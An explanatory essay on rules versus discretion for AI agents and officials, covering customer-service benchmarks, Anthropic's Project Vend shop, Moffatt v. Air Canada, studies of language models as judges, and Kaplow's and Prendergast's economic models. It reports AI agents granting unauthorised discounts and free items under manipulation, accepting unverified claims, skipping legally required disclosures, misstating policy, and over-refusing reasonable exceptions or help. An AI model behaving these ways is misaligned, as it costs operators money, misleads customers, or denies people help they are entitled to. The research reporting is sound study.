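In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) test agents on fixed procedures, such as the steps for approving a loan. In their benchmark, JourneyBench, an agent scores zero for a conversation if it leaves out a step, adds one or takes them in the wrong order. An agent would therefore score zero if it made one extra enquiry with its tools because something in the customer's account seemed odd.

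The researchers compared giving the agent the whole procedure at the start with showing it only the current step and the tools for that step. Step-by-step control raised the average score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 0.564 to 0.717. The smaller and cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with step-by-step control, higher than GPT-4o with the full procedure. Operators therefore have a financial reason to prefer fixed procedures even when capable models are available, because a cheaper model can follow them. All four authors work at Observe.AI, which sells this kind of system and says it handles more than 6,000 calls a day.

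Strict procedures can also protect the customer. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated services. When a customer phones to dispute a payment, for instance, a bank that wants the complaint in writing must by law tell the customer so and provide an address. An agent that files the dispute but doesn't tell the customer to write in has withheld information the law requires it to give.

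The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but only 13.8% of runs also followed the required process. This is a strict standard because a single missed requirement fails the run. Another language model also judged many of the requirements. Even so, most runs that reached the right outcome were judged to have missed at least one requirement. An agent with more freedom to adapt might skip required steps more often, and customers who don't know about those steps can't ask for them.

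### Project Vend: a shop that gave discounts to whoever asked

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Unlike simulated customers, Anthropic's employees shared tips and tested the agent for fun, and they quickly learned how to use its discretion.

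According to Anthropic, employees talked Claudius into giving out many discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

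Few of these customers were in difficulty, so the discounts were hardly merciful. People got them by asking, so anyone too polite or too busy to argue paid full price. Marvin Frankel objected to sympathetic judges for the same reason.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models and better tools, and made Claudius follow procedures. Claudius had to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic counted this requirement among the most effective changes and wrote that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

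Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. It refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which both cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it.

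The shop did begin to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have happened in spite of the manager. Other things had also changed, including the instructions and the tools, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. The manager was probably lenient because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. A human supervisor would at least have a different temperament from the agent. An operator that wants one AI agent to limit another's generosity may need a different model, or a fixed limit that neither agent can waive.

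Claudius also accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this. It later announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual head of the business, and the people running the experiment had to intervene.

### What a sad story costs when anyone can tell it

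Preventing manipulation is a better reason to refuse exceptions than most operators' other motives, because it would apply even to an airline that wanted to be kind. Suppose 1,000 passengers with basic economy tickets ask to change their dates, and 20 of them have lost a relative. The agent allows a free change for anyone who mentions a death. If one in 20 of the other 980 passengers invents a death, the agent grants 69 changes, 49 of them to people who lied. If the airline loses a second $150 fare on each change, it gives up $3,000 to help bereaved passengers and $7,350 to passengers who lied.

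Human staff hear invented stories too, but lying to a person takes some nerve, and a story that works on one employee may fail with the next. Copies of the same AI agent are more alike, so a passenger who finds a story that works can post it online for others to use. If the agent is inconsistent, a passenger can try again. GPT-5 used the upgrade workaround in one of its four runs of the family-emergency task. If that were its true rate and each conversation were independent, a passenger who tried four times would have a 68% chance of getting the workaround at least once. The airline could prevent this by letting the agent see earlier conversations, but until it does, passengers who keep trying will tend to get more exceptions than those who accept the first refusal.

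The obvious safeguard is to require proof, such as a death certificate. Somebody whose mother died yesterday may not have one yet, which is the kind of difficulty American welfare applicants had with documents. An AI agent could reduce the burden by accepting other evidence, such as a funeral director's email or a newspaper notice, and checking it within seconds. But the same technology makes false evidence easier to produce, a problem that governments also face with AI-written claims. Whether honest passengers would benefit depends on whether checking improves faster than forgery.

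An airline could instead limit the loss without judging anybody's honesty. It might allow each customer one free change every few years for any family emergency, with no proof required. An agent could apply this lenient rule without weighing the circumstances.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Operators also restrain their agents because they may have to honour what an agent promises. The best-known case involved another bereaved airline passenger. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

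In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because Air Canada was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

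The chatbot misstated Air Canada's policy, and would presumably have told any other passenger who asked the same thing. It made no exception for Moffatt, although people sometimes cite the case as an example of a chatbot being kinder than the airline. Air Canada already offered bereaved passengers a lower fare, and the dispute was about when they had to ask for it. Only the airline's staff had discretion in this case, and they chose not to honour the mistake.

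The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but California lawmakers have reached a similar position. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that uses AI can't defend itself against a claim for damages by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Liability of this kind gives operators a reason to make their agents accurate, which helps customers. It also gives them a reason to forbid agents to promise anything beyond the written policy, because an unauthorised promise made out of kindness could bind the company as firmly as one made by mistake. Operators face less pressure to prevent wrongful refusals. If the chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that Air Canada offered no bereavement fares, the legal claim might have been just as good, but Moffatt would probably never have discovered the error.

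## Language models as judges: able to weigh circumstances, but inclined to follow the rule

Claude Opus 4.5 looked for ways round an airline's policy when a passenger had lost a relative. But researchers have mostly found that language models asked to act as judges apply the law as written, even though they register the sympathetic details and sometimes mention them. Lawyers call this formalism, which means deciding by legal rule or precedent alone, regardless of sympathy or consequences. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to what they think is fair or sensible, and should sometimes depart from a rule for that reason.

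### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding atrocities because he had supplied the forces that committed them. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

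Some judges received an earlier decision that this proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The others received one that required the proof, which favoured overturning the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant. He was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers treated these details as legally irrelevant because the appeal concerned his guilt, not his sentence. They later gave the same case to 91 law students.

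In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four conditions. The percentages below are calculated from the differences between groups that they report.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o upheld | Judges upheld | Students upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
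| Overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The gap is largest in the first row, where precedent was against the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, while most of the judges overturned it. Overall, GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent but not to sympathy, and the judges did the reverse.

"Formalist" slightly overstates how closely GPT-4o followed precedent. When precedent favoured overturning the conviction, the model upheld it in 76% of runs, more often than the students did. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, because appeal courts uphold most decisions and the model's training texts would reflect that. The judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when precedent was on his side as when it was against him, which neither school of thought would predict. There were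 only about eight judges per condition, so chance may explain this result.

The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so judges were legally free to disagree with it. The influence of sympathy is harder to defend. A judge might have taken remorse as a sign that the man never intended the crimes, but no judge wrote this or mentioned sympathy at all. A defendant whom the judges disliked would have found nothing in their written reasons to appeal against. Marvin Frankel made a similar point about sentencing.

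### Prompting the model to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o behave more like the professionals. They asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, and in every condition it predicted that 17 or 18 would vote to uphold. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but wrote that this "does not negate his culpability". The instruction also made GPT-4o less responsive to precedent, which moved its results slightly closer to the judges', but sympathy had no effect.

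The researchers also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's 1949 essay about trapped explorers who kill and eat a companion, in which five fictional judges disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of Fuller's judges would uphold the sympathetic man's conviction, two would depart from precedent and overturn it, and one would be unable to decide. But when told to apply those judges' philosophies itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Even as a legal realist, it argued that following the precedent served justice and accountability.

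Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect. When GPT-4o was asked to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, it agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran count this as bringing the model closer to the judges, but the judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant.

They attribute the failures to models learning the "official story" of law. Judges give only their legal reasons in published opinions, as the 31 judges did in the experiment, so a model trained on such texts can learn little about how sympathy affects decisions.

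Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other models and settings. In 12 of 14 repetitions the model decided more like the students than like the judges, and both exceptions were with GPT-4.1. Sympathy helped the defendant in three repetitions (two with Llama 4 Scout, one with GPT-4.1) and hurt him in one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models had read the documents in full, whereas GPT-4o had read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries left out the sympathetic details, but that seems unlikely because, by their own account, those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

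### A car accident and a cap on damages

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) based their second study on a more ordinary dispute than a war-crimes appeal. They took it from an experiment with 61 federal judges (Klerman and Spamann, 2024). A woman is severely injured while a friend is driving. A court has valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law caps it at $250,000, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

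Klerman and Spamann told some of the judges to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others were to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where judges follow a standard instead and use the law of whichever state is most closely connected with the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived, and they always set the accident in a different state. They also varied which of the two was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

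GPT-5 decided the case 200 times, 25 in each of eight conditions, and chose the correct law every time. The judges chose it 52% of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to GPT-5's choices or the judges'.

| Where the judge sits | Correct law | Damages | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | $750,000 | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
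| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | $250,000 | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | $750,000 | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | $250,000 | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges applied the correct law 70% of the time when it gave the woman full compensation and 32% of the time when it capped her damages. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought the cap was unjust and avoided it where they could. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps. The two Wyoming judges who avoided the cap said openly that they relied on a public policy exception.

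Much of the rest was plain error. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly avoided the cap, nine wrote that the two people lived in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, but the rule depends on where they lived when it happened. Five of the nine judges who wrongly *imposed* the cap made the same mistake, which suggests it wasn't a pretext for helping the woman.

Some of the South Dakota "errors" may not have been errors. The standard lists several factors to weigh, including where the injury occurred, and says only that a shared home state is "likely" to matter most. A judge who weighed these factors and chose the accident state was using the discretion the standard allows, as Posner and Saran accept. GPT-5 chose the shared home state in all 100 South Dakota runs, so its perfect score may simply mean that it treated the standard as a rule.

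Of the other recent models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%. GPT-4.1 scored only 50%, because it applied the law of the shared home state even in Wyoming, where the rule forbids it. GPT-4o scored 90%, and in a third of its wrong answers it gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason. A preference for full compensation therefore appeared in some models, but not in the two that scored 100%.

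These comparisons are between a single model and a few dozen people. The 200 runs of GPT-5 measure how consistent that model is, not how much 200 different decision-makers would disagree. Even a single model can be inconsistent, since 24 of GPT-4o's 100 decisions changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with identical settings. The judges also had an hour or less and no clerks.

The bigger limitation is that the law in both experiments made sympathy irrelevant, so ignoring it was legally correct. An official deciding a late benefit claim would be right to ignore the claimant's hospital stay under a strict 30-day rule, but wrong to ignore it if the law had a hardship clause. Neither study tests a case where the law makes such circumstances relevant.

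### When the circumstances are supposed to count

Several other experiments come closer to testing it. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025, revised April 2026), DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral gave 303 people and 13 models a policy and a case that fell just outside it. In one scenario, a shop accepted returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer's shirt had arrived torn. Nearly 73% of people would have taken it back. In another, a family earned one dollar more than the limit for a welfare benefit, and 79% of people would have paid the benefit.

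The models nearly always refused to make an exception to a rule. People became stricter as the breach grew. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's area, but 91% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused both. Telling them to reason as consequentialists or virtue ethicists made little difference, because they used the theory to justify refusing. GPT-4o declined to spend one cent more than a friend's $10 limit on flour for a birthday cake, and its stated reason was that doing so would show a lack of integrity.

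Whether the participants were right depends on the scenario. The shirt policy plainly wasn't meant for goods that arrive damaged. But a welfare official has no authority to ignore an income limit, and an AFDC auditor would have recorded the payment as an error. The participants also didn't have to pay for the exceptions they favoured.

After prompting had failed to change the models' behaviour, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained OpenAI models on 50 examples of people explaining their decisions. The models then made exceptions more as people did, even in unfamiliar scenarios. Training on the explanations worked better than training on the answers alone. This casts some doubt on Posner and Saran's speculation that developers may be unable to build models that decide like human judges, though a decision about a torn shirt is very different from a ruling on an appeal. The result also suggests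 that an operator could choose how rigid its model should be.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models also deferred to rules when advising people rather than deciding cases. Models from seven families declined to help in 75% of responses to users trying to get round an unjust, absurd or illegitimate rule, sometimes after discussing what was wrong with it.

In criminal sentencing, the law usually requires judges to weigh circumstances. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on 128 of them. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments: the one the court gave, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that rested on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers then checked which of the three was closest to the model's outcome.

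| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |

The four commercial models usually reached an outcome like the court's. When they didn't, they erred towards the rigid judgment 39 times and towards the unsupported one 14 times. Qwen, a smaller model that anyone can download, erred mostly towards the unsupported judgment. The commercial models therefore still lean towards the rule, but only slightly compared with the models in the shirt and welfare scenarios, which almost always refused. In those scenarios, the policy mentioned no exceptions and most of the models were older.

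The test may overstate the models' ability. The cases were public, so some could have been in the training data, although Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes. Posner and Saran avoided real cases partly for this reason. The models also received comparable precedents and were scored only on the outcome, so a model could have copied the usual sentence without weighing the defendant's circumstances. But because the court's decision counts as correct, a model that judged better than the court would score lower.

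Results from social services are less encouraging. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested off-the-shelf models on deciding who should get priority for help with homelessness. The models were inconsistent unless they received explicit information about risk, and their decisions matched neither the official points system nor the choices of experienced caseworkers, who draw on local knowledge that may never appear in a file.

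A direct test would keep the facts the same and change only whether the law contains a hardship clause. If the late claimant lost without the clause and won with it, the model would be using discretion when the law allowed it. The model should also refuse a claimant who was late for no good reason, since otherwise it would merely have learned to approve claims whenever the law contains such a clause.

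### Is departing from the rule a mistake?

A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the war-crimes study shows either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran lean towards the latter. They argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals.

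This doesn't follow, because students may be unfit to run a court and still be right that remorse doesn't affect what the prosecution must prove. The argument also depends on the professionals having departed from the law because experience had taught them when to do so, but 14 of the 61 judges in the car-accident case had misunderstood the legal test and looked at where the driver lived after he had moved.

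Their better argument is that no legislature foresees every case, and judges who can soften a rule prevent results that would discredit the law. Posner and Saran apply this argument to bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a predictive model could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model did better partly because many judges were also considering the seriousness of the offence and public safety. Realists might defend what those judges did as a sensible correction of a narrow statute, though formalists would call it disobedience.

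But softening a rule for one person can harm another. In the car-accident case, the driver would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself, and the Kansas legislature had chosen to protect people like him. The two Wyoming judges who cited public policy at least gave him a reason he could challenge on appeal. When judges are moved by a defendant's remorse but write only about precedent, the losing side can't challenge what influenced them.

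Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object on different grounds to using language models in judging. They criticise a proposal by some American judges and scholars to ask models what words in legal texts ordinarily mean. The federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested this in a 2024 case about whether the term "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. Supporters hope that consulting models would leave less to the judge's own preferences.

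Pruss and Allen reply that somebody still has to choose the model, the wording of the question and the relevant context. If every judge used the same prompt, their answers might become more consistent, but the value judgements would come from the training data and the developers' design decisions. They also deny that the meaning of a legal term is a fact that can be measured. Whether "no vehicles in the park" covers a pushchair depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the rule, and deciding what is reasonable is part of judging.

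Others doubt that the method even achieves its own aims. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found in controlled experiments that models' answers about ordinary meaning were not robust, and *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls the supporters' results "brittle and frequently arbitrary". GPT-5 did better in the car-accident case, where it had all the legal materials and gave the same answers after the researchers reworded its instructions. Such reliability would weaken the practical objection, but it wouldn't settle whose values the model applies.

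Pruss and Allen's last objection applies however good the models are. They argue that a judge has a duty to decide the case, and breaks that duty by handing the decision to a model, an opinion poll or a coin, even if the result is fair. They would let a judge treat a model's answer about the word "vehicle" as flawed evidence, but never ask the model whether the parent with the pushchair broke the rule. Posner reached a similar conclusion about close cases in an April 2026 lecture, saying "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

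This argument is strong for courts, whose authority rests partly on who decides, but weaker for a benefits office that already lets software compare two dates. Posner and Saran can imagine AI settling low-stakes disputes that only require applying a rule mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. Under that arrangement, the claimant who spent three weeks in hospital would lose at first, and somebody could consider her reason only if she appealed.

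## Two economic models of why rules win, and what cheap judgement would change

Having a person hear an appeal costs much more than checking one date against another. The legal economist Louis Kaplow used such cost differences to explain the choice between rules and standards, and his account implies that cheap machine judgement should lead organisations to use more standards. The economist Canice Prendergast started from a different problem: people usually want a benefit whether or not they qualify for it. If he is right, cheap judgement will change less than Kaplow's account suggests.

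### How many cases justify a rule

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares what rules and standards cost to create and apply. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) uses water pollution as an example. A rule might list the substances a factory may not release, while a standard might forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide which ones qualify. Somebody has to study the danger either way, but under the rule the government pays for the study once, whereas under the standard the parties and the court may pay for it again in every case.

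A rule therefore usually costs more to write and less to apply. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them once. After n cases, the rule has cost R + rn and the standard has cost S + sn. The two totals are equal at

n* = (R − S) / (s − r)

With fewer cases than that the standard is cheaper, and with more cases the rule is.

Suppose a benefits office needs a policy on late claims. A rule costs $1,000,000 to write, because officials have to research and debate every exception, and $5 to apply to each claim. A standard that requires claims "within a reasonable time" costs $100,000 to write and $200 to apply, because an official has to read the file. The rule costs $900,000 more to write but saves $195 per claim, so it is cheaper overall above about 4,600 claims. If software can read the file for $6, the rule saves only $1 per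 claim and is cheaper only above 900,000 claims.

| | Standard costs $200 to apply | Standard costs $6 to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even number of cases | About 4,600 | 900,000 |
| Cheaper choice for 50,000 cases | Rule, by $8.9 million | Standard, by $850,000 |
| Cheaper choice for 11 million cases | Rule, by $2.1 billion | Rule, by $10.1 million |

The Dutch tax authority, which automated partly to save money, handles about 11 million tax returns a year. An office of that size would still save money by using a rule, but so little per case that it could easily prefer the standard for other reasons. If the standard cost $5 or less per case to apply, the rule would not be cheaper, however many cases there were.

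The same software might help write rules by searching old files for circumstances that deserve an exception. If it cut the cost of writing the rule to $150,000, the break-even point would fall from 900,000 cases to 50,000. So the effect of cheap software depends on whether it reduces the cost of applying standards more than the cost of writing rules.

### When outcomes fit badly

The formula so far ignores bad decisions. Let x be the average cost per case of bad results under the rule, and y the average under the standard. The break-even point becomes

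n* = (R − S) / [(s + y) − (r + x)]

Suppose the rule produces a bad result in 5% of cases and the standard in 2%, and each bad result costs a claimant $2,000. Then x is $100 and y is $40. If an official reads each file, the rule becomes cheaper after about 6,700 cases, so a large office should still use it. If software applies the standard for $6 a case, each case costs $46 under the standard and $105 under the rule. The denominator is now negative, so the standard is cheaper from the first case.

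But claimants bear the cost of mistakes, and the office may leave that cost out of its calculation. An office with a million late claims would save $100,000 by choosing the rule, while its claimants would lose $60 million more than under the standard. The Australian government, which wanted revenue, budgeted for Robodebt in much the same way. Cheap judgement makes standards better for operators and claimants combined, but an operator will adopt them only if it has to count what its mistakes cost claimants.

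Kaplow also counted the time and money people spend finding out what the law requires. They can look up a rule more easily than they can guess how a court will apply a standard, so they are more likely to follow a rule. This matters a great deal for speed limits and pollution. Kaplow thought it might matter less when an office decides who is eligible for a benefit, where an accurate decision is also worth more because it directly affects what happens next. A deadline is partly meant to make people claim promptly, but knowing the law better would not have helped the woman in hospital claim any sooner.

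Kaplow warned against assuming that standards take more circumstances into account than rules do. A tax code distinguishes many more situations than a jury would if asked to set a fair tax, and a court does not commission expert studies to settle a small negligence dispute. The benefits office could likewise write a detailed rule with an exception for hospital stays, while an overworked official applying a standard of "a reasonable time" might look only at the date. Claimants whose reasons nobody foresaw would benefit from cheap judgement only if the software could also weigh their circumstances.

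### Why an employer might ignore valid complaints

In Kaplow's model, an office can find out the facts if it spends enough. But in practice, much of the evidence comes from the person who wants the benefit. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) worked out how this affects the supervision of front-line officials.

Employers often rely on complaints to find mistakes, because checking every decision is expensive. A shop can do this fairly safely, since a customer who gets the wrong goods will usually bring them back. A benefits office will hear from people it wrongly refuses, but not from people it wrongly pays. Its officials know they can avoid nearly all complaints by approving everyone, so an employer that punishes them for complaints encourages them to do that.

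In Prendergast's model, an official decides whether to give clients a benefit for which half of them qualify. The official judges each client correctly with probability q, and is penalised if an investigation shows that the decision was wrong. Clients know whether they qualify, always want the benefit, and complain only if the official has wrongly refused them. Investigations always reveal whether the decision was right, but each additional one costs the employer more than the last.

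Every complaint in the model is valid, so the employer would ideally investigate them all. Under one of Prendergast's assumptions about costs, it would also check approvals as often as they turn out to be wrong, which is 20% of the time for an official who is right 80% of the time. A client who seems not to qualify then comes to this official.

- If the official refuses, there is a 20% chance that this is a mistake. The client then complains and the employer investigates, so the risk of a penalty is 20%.
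- If the official approves, there is an 80% chance that this is a mistake, but nobody complains. The employer checks only one approval in five, so the risk of a penalty is 16%.

The official does better by approving a client who probably doesn't qualify. To prevent this, the employer has to make refusing less risky for the official or approving more risky. The cheapest solution is to do some of both, by ignoring some complaints the employer knows are valid and checking more approvals than it otherwise would. The table applies Prendergast's equations to officials of different ability.

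| Official's accuracy | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a penalty for refusing | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Risk of a penalty for approving | 24% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Valid complaints the employer should ignore | 21% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Approvals it should check | 53% instead of 40% | 24% instead of 20% | 5.2% instead of 5% |

The first two rows show the official's risks before the employer adjusts its checks. The third row implies that the employer should ignore most complaints when its officials are worst at their jobs, which is bad for clients. Inaccurate officials have the most to fear from complaints, so they are the most tempted to give in. On the same assumptions, Prendergast shows that such an organisation investigates more cases overall but corrects fewer mistakes. It may also delay decisions, because officials who have had more time to become certain are less afraid to refuse.

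The Los Angeles police provide some evidence. Before 1998 the department typically investigated 50–70% of complaints against officers, according to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, and afterwards it investigated all of them. It dismissed 55 officers in 1998, compared with an average of 13 a year from 1992 to 1997. By 2001 arrests for drug offences had fallen by half, and Prendergast summed up the officers' new approach as "drive and wave". This fits the model, because a suspect whom the police leave alone doesn't complain. But the department had tightened its oversight after reports of misconduct in an anti-gang squad, so some of the missing arrests may have been ones officers should never have made. Shootings involving officers also fell by 45% in 1998, which the tighter oversight was presumably meant to achieve.

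### When complaints help

The argument depends on clients wanting something the employer would rather not give them. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that when clients and the employer want the same thing, listening to clients improves decisions, and better-informed clients improve them further. Few patients want heart surgery they don't need, so a hospital can trust their complaints about a surgeon.

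An organisation can sometimes bring its clients' interests closer to its own by charging a price. An airline can sell flexible tickets, so that only passengers who value flexibility ask for it. A health plan can make patients pay part of the cost of a test, although this leaves them less well insured against illness. A benefits office can hardly charge poor people for the help they need. *Bureaucratic Responses* (Prendergast, 2016) attributes several familiar faults of public offices to the lack of prices: they ignore the most credible complaints, give the worst service to the clients who value it most, and demand the most paperwork from those who already know what they need.

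The case for ignoring complaints is also weaker if somebody else can report the opposite mistake, as a victim can when the police fail to make an arrest. The case fails if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval. Prendergast's example is an emergency call, where it may be best to send help to whoever asks.

The model also assumes that the employer wants the right answer. UnitedHealth and other insurers save money when a wrongful denial stands, so they can't cite Prendergast to justify ignoring a valid appeal. He showed why an employer that cares about accuracy might look indifferent to its clients, but an outsider who sees only the ignored complaints can't easily tell such an employer from one that is trying to save money.

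### Should the official be on the client's side?

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, later argued that the best official to hire often doesn't share the employer's preferences. Some organisations need officials who care more about clients than the employer does, and others need officials who are hostile to clients.

The reason is that officials on fixed pay work hard to find the truth if they care about the result, so an official who cares about clients will investigate carefully only if accurate decisions make clients better off as a group. Suppose a payment is worth $300 to a client who qualifies and $200 to one who doesn't, and careless officials make equal numbers of both mistakes.

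| | Complaints work | Complaints are useless |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals that the employer corrects | 70% | 10% |
| Wrongful payments that the employer corrects | 10% | 10% |
| What clients gain when the official avoids a wrongful refusal | 30% of $300 = $90 | 90% of $300 = $270 |
| What clients lose when the official avoids a wrongful payment | 90% of $200 = $180 | 90% of $200 = $180 |
| Effect of accuracy on clients as a group | Lose $90 | Gain $90 |

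In the first column, clients are better off with a careless official, because they can get mistakes that hurt them corrected and keep the ones that help them. An official who sympathises with clients therefore has little reason to look closely, so the employer gets better work from one who hates to see money go to the wrong people. In the second column, the sympathetic official is the better choice.

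*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), a draft of the paper, applies this to several occupations. Patients often can't tell whether a diagnosis is wrong, and investigating a doctor is expensive, so hospitals should hire doctors who care about patients. Police officers and tax inspectors deal with people who want to be let off whether or not they are guilty, so a suspicious temperament is useful. According to the draft, there is less reason to choose sympathetic people as benefits officials than as doctors, because people who don't qualify gain so much from a payment.

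The draft assumes the employer can see what the official has found out, so a hostile official can't refuse everyone. Without that safeguard, hostility may produce bad decisions instead of careful ones, as it did at the Dutch benefits office, which was partly trying to avoid blame for fraud.

Hiring the right people is also difficult when applicants can hide their views. Prendergast argues that a job like this may attract both the people the employer most wants and those it least wants. Someone who thinks a strict benefits policy is cruel might join a benefits office to soften it. An operator can test a language model's leanings before using it, which is easier than finding out what an applicant really thinks.

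### What machines change in Prendergast's model

Making judgement cheaper does not remove the problem, because the client wants the payment regardless of what it costs to assess the claim. One of Prendergast's worked examples assumes that the official's effort costs almost nothing, and the employer still ignores valid complaints.

Better judgement reduces the distortion, which nearly disappears at 95% accuracy (see the earlier table). Cheaper checking also helps, and may matter more. If checks cost a fifth less, the employer of the 80%-accurate official would check 25% of approvals instead of 20%. The risk of approving against one's own judgement would then rise from 16% to 20%, the same as the risk of refusing, and the employer could afford to investigate every valid complaint. So making payments cheaper to check could help people who have been wrongly refused.

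However, a check is useful only if it discovers the truth, and Prendergast assumes that it always does. Software can compare a claimant's stated income with an employer's records, but it can't do much to verify that somebody was sitting with a dying child if the only evidence is the claimant's own account. Prendergast also leaves out people who complain even though they know the refusal was right, because in his model the investigation would always expose them. If claimants can deceive the software, they have a reason to make such complaints.

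Although software has no job to lose, an AI agent can come under the same kind of pressure as a human official if its operator selects or trains it by customer ratings, which reward giving in. Anthropic had to restrict its overgenerous shopkeeping agent so that it would resist manipulation. Instead of relying on ratings, an airline could judge its agent on a random sample of decisions, including the ones that pleased the customer.

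### Forecasts that the choice will disappear

Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that lawmakers will no longer have to choose between rules and standards. A machine will translate the legislature's goals into a huge catalogue of simple commands, which Casey and Niblett call "microdirectives", and tell people which one applies when they have to act. For example, a driver would see a speed limit worked out for that car, road and weather, instead of a sign showing everyone the same limit. The command would be as clear as a rule and would suit the circumstances as well as a standard does.

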